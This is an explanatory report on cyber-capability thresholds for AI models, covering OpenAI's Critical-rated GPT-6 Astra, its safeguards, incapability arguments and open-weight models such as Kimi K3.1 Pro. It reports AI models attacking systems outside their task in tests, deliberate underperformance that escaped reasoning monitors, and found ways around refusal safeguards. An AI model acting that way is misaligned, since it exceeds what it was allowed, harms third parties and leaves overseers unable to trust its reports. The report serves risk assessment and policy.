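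The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from two trials on widely used software. Astra received the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could direct up to 64 other agents. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety and checked its findings but were not allowed to suggest ideas. In one trial, Astra got past a browser's protections after 29 hours and could run its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain higher privileges.

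Two products are weak evidence for a claim about "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but it tested without internet access, which may explain part of the difference.

OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", or how it weighed Irregular's results against its own, so the finding was partly a judgement. Astra's later success on AISI's hardened but undefended Zero Energy network supports the finding.

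#### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The company had to show that they covered both people misusing Astra and Astra attacking something nobody had asked it to attack.

For misuse, OpenAI considered three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions. It asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort needed to cause each one. This question concerns bottlenecks, the sixth linking assumption. The public account includes neither the answers nor an estimate of how likely any of the disasters is.

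The safeguards work in layers, starting with training Astra to refuse harmful requests. It now refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber prompts designed to trick earlier models, compared with 59% for Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would get through at least once about 59% of the time, though in practice the chances are not independent. An attacker also has to get past software that scans conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

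Four outside companies looked for ways around these safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for being serious. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning, found some that produced help with exploits. The company says it has added protections against them, and it considers it likely that any model of this kind has other ways around its safeguards.

Vetted security professionals can apply for a more permissive version, called Daybreak Blue. In one set of tasks, the model has to write a small exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, which is routine work for defenders but also useful to attackers. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The underlying capability is the same, so a stolen Daybreak account could be very valuable to a criminal. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires individual members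 to turn on extra account security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes a specialised model for defenders that the company added in November.

The evidence about unrequested attacks is mixed. OpenAI reports that when it recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident in a simulation, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in AISI's tests, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so the rate in real use could differ. OpenAI has added a monitor that can stop such behaviour, but it runs alongside the model's work and may intervene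 only after the harm is done.

OpenAI's case for release therefore rested mainly on disputing the fourth linking assumption, that attackers can get the capability. The company accepted that Astra could do serious harm but argued that its safeguards would stop attackers from using it that way. It also set the threshold, ran most of the tests, decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and published only a summary of the report behind that decision. Because OpenAI didn't define "sufficiently" with a number, outsiders can't tell how weak the safeguards would have to be before it would hold a model back.

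### Arguing that a model is incapable

A developer can argue that a weaker model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards. The template by Goemans and colleagues, which AISI posted in November 2024, sets out this argument. The developer lists the ways the model might cause serious harm and turns each one into proxy tasks, simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. The developer then specifies the test conditions and reports the results.

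The table applies this to an invented case, in which a developer worries that a novice could use its model to attack a water company. The proxy task is to exploit a known flaw in an unguarded copy of the company's software.

| Claim | Support in the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangers covers what matters | Experts helped to choose the scenarios | The harm comes by a route that nobody listed, such as mass fraud |
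| Anyone who can do the real thing can do the proxy task | The copy is unguarded and the flaw is public | The attacker uses a stolen password and never needs an exploit |
| The test gives the model as much help as the attacker could | The testers use a good scaffold and a large budget | Somebody publishes a better scaffold a month later |
| The model can't do the proxy task | It fails 50 times out of 50 | The task is broken, or the model fails on purpose |

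Even 50 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which would matter if an attacker could keep trying without being noticed.

Because the proxy task is easier than the real attack, a developer learns more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose an analyst thinks that 20% of models of a certain kind could seriously help an attacker. With good elicitation, 95% of the dangerous models pass the proxy task, and so do 60% of the harmless ones. A failure then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 3%, while a pass raises it only to 28%. Poor elicitation makes a failure much less informative. If only 50% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones pass, a failure lowers the chance only to 15%.

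David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This seems to contradict the previous point, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks because Krueger was talking about proof. When a system fails a test, that doesn't prove it lacks the capability, because somebody may later find a better way to bring it out. The failure can still be evidence that danger is much less likely. A successful attack on a real product does prove that the system has a capability, but it doesn't prove that much harm will follow.

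#### Why the argument has become harder to make

The best models now fail mostly on very hard tasks, and these failures are much weaker evidence of low risk than failures on easier tasks. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but it can still do a lot of damage with skills that those challenges don't require.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in another field. After extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods.

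Developers also have more reason than in 2024 to worry about models that fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, the company's monitors of the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one test and none on another, Gooding reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. The findings don't cast doubt on Astra's high cyber scores, since a model hiding its ability would have scored lower. They matter more for a future model that scores surprisingly badly, because its developer would struggle to show that it had not failed on purpose.

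The argument is still useful for cheaper models. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models it released later in September, as High rather than Critical. In doing so, it claims that they can't do what Astra can.

### When anyone can download the model

OpenAI's safeguards work only because attackers have to reach Astra through OpenAI. Such safeguards can't protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The fourth assumption is nearly true by default for these models, so governments try to estimate how soon open-weight models will match the best closed ones.

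AISI estimates how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The last row of the table comes from a later test.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Test | Lag |
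|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 70 isolated tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 70 isolated tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three new ranges | About 4 months |

If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then a model that lags the best by 4 to 7 months can handle tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long. This is a rough guide because progress comes in jumps. AISI said in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so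 it probably overestimated the lag slightly.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker may prefer a weaker, cheaper model if failed attempts carry little risk.

#### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the model's parameters. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, but CAISI (2026) reports that the model never used any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20.

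The size of the lag therefore depends on the measure. The first closed models finished The Last Ones in April, so Kimi K3 was about three months behind by that measure. It was further behind in writing exploits, because in results from May, Mythos Preview could already exploit 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code.

The comparison measured capability rather than what a criminal could use. The evaluators switched off the outer safeguards that protect the public versions of the American models, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An ordinary criminal would therefore get less help from the American models than their scores suggest, but about as much from Kimi K3 as the test showed. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's parameters under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, but a licence is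 unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was more cautious with the next version. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the parameters in November.

The model was still good at cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, and that it is the first open-weight model to reach this level. It may have done so because these ranges depend less on writing exploits, the skill Moonshot reduced, than on finding a way through a network. Someone with the model's weights could also try to restore its exploit-writing skill through further training.

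AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two on one range, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The 95% intervals for the true success rates are about 7% to 65% and 3% to 56%, so "comparable" means only that ten attempts each were too few to show a difference. Neither model finished Zero Energy, which both Astra models have solved, so the best closed models are still clearly ahead.

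*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. If failed runs cost the same, three successes in ten would mean about $140 per success, still well within an amateur's budget. Faisal adds that AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and that Kimi refused no requests.

The new Kimi model's size still limits who can use it. The previous model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and the new one is about as large, far too big for a home computer. A small gang would have to rent powerful machines or pay a company that runs the model for customers, and that company could cut the gang off. A state or a rich criminal group could run the model privately.

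### Describing the attacker before release

Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, so the developer has to think about attackers beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. It proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has its own tiers, so a developer can rate skill and money separately, which RAND's scale does not allow.

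The developer should write the attacker profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their plan of analysis before a trial. Suppose the profile describes three programmers with no hacking experience, $20,000, rented servers and two months. The testers then know whom to recruit for an uplift trial, how many tokens to allow and which scaffolds to try. If the model turns out to help such a group, the developer can't claim afterwards that it only meant to protect against less capable attackers.

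This would be useful even for closed models, as OpenAI's account of Astra shows. OpenAI says it assessed both "well-resourced actors and smaller operations", a description that could cover almost anyone.

A profile describes what attackers have. It doesn't cover how many attackers exist or whether they would choose to use the model, so it helps with the second, fourth and sixth linking assumptions but doesn't resolve the fifth. It can also go out of date, because people will keep building better scaffolds for a published model. The project deliberately excludes the question of how much risk is acceptable. Governments recognise that withholding a model's parameters is one of the strongest safeguards, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to insist on it.

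### Whether to act on capability or wait for a risk estimate

The strongest practical reason to act on capability is speed. OpenAI tightened its controls within days of seeing Astra's first results. SaferAI's risk models needed dozens of expert judgements for a single scenario, and new AI models soon overtook the benchmarks that the risk models relied on. Some of the danger also doesn't come from criminals. In the Hugging Face incident, the AI agents chose the target themselves, so an estimate of how many gangs would adopt the model would not have captured this risk.

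But a threshold doesn't show how much restriction is worthwhile. For users with ordinary access, Astra refuses or fails nearly all requests to confirm a flaw by exploiting it, which hinders defenders as well as attackers.

How much harm such a restriction prevents depends on what else attackers can get. Suppose that releasing a closed model without restrictions would add $100 million a year to the harm from cybercrime if no similar model were available. If a free model already gives attackers 80% of the same benefit, restricting the closed one prevents only $20 million of harm a year, while defenders lose as much as they would if the free model didn't exist. Anthropic made this kind of objection to the American restrictions of June 2026, and testing only its own models' capabilities could not have settled the dispute.

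OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, so a model far more capable than Astra would get the same label. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and the threshold can't show whether safeguards that were adequate for the slower model are adequate for the faster one. OpenAI will have to define a higher level or start estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards.

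Decisions that are harder to reverse should require more evidence. A capability test alone can justify temporary limits on a closed model, because the developer can lift them when better evidence arrives. Pauses in training are also reversible, and OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on 28 August, once it had new security rules in place. A restriction that lasts for years needs an estimate of what it prevents and how much it hinders defenders. Publishing a model's parameters requires the most evidence beforehand, including an assessment of what attackers could do with future tools, because the developer can't recall the model if later tests reveal a problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one such release.
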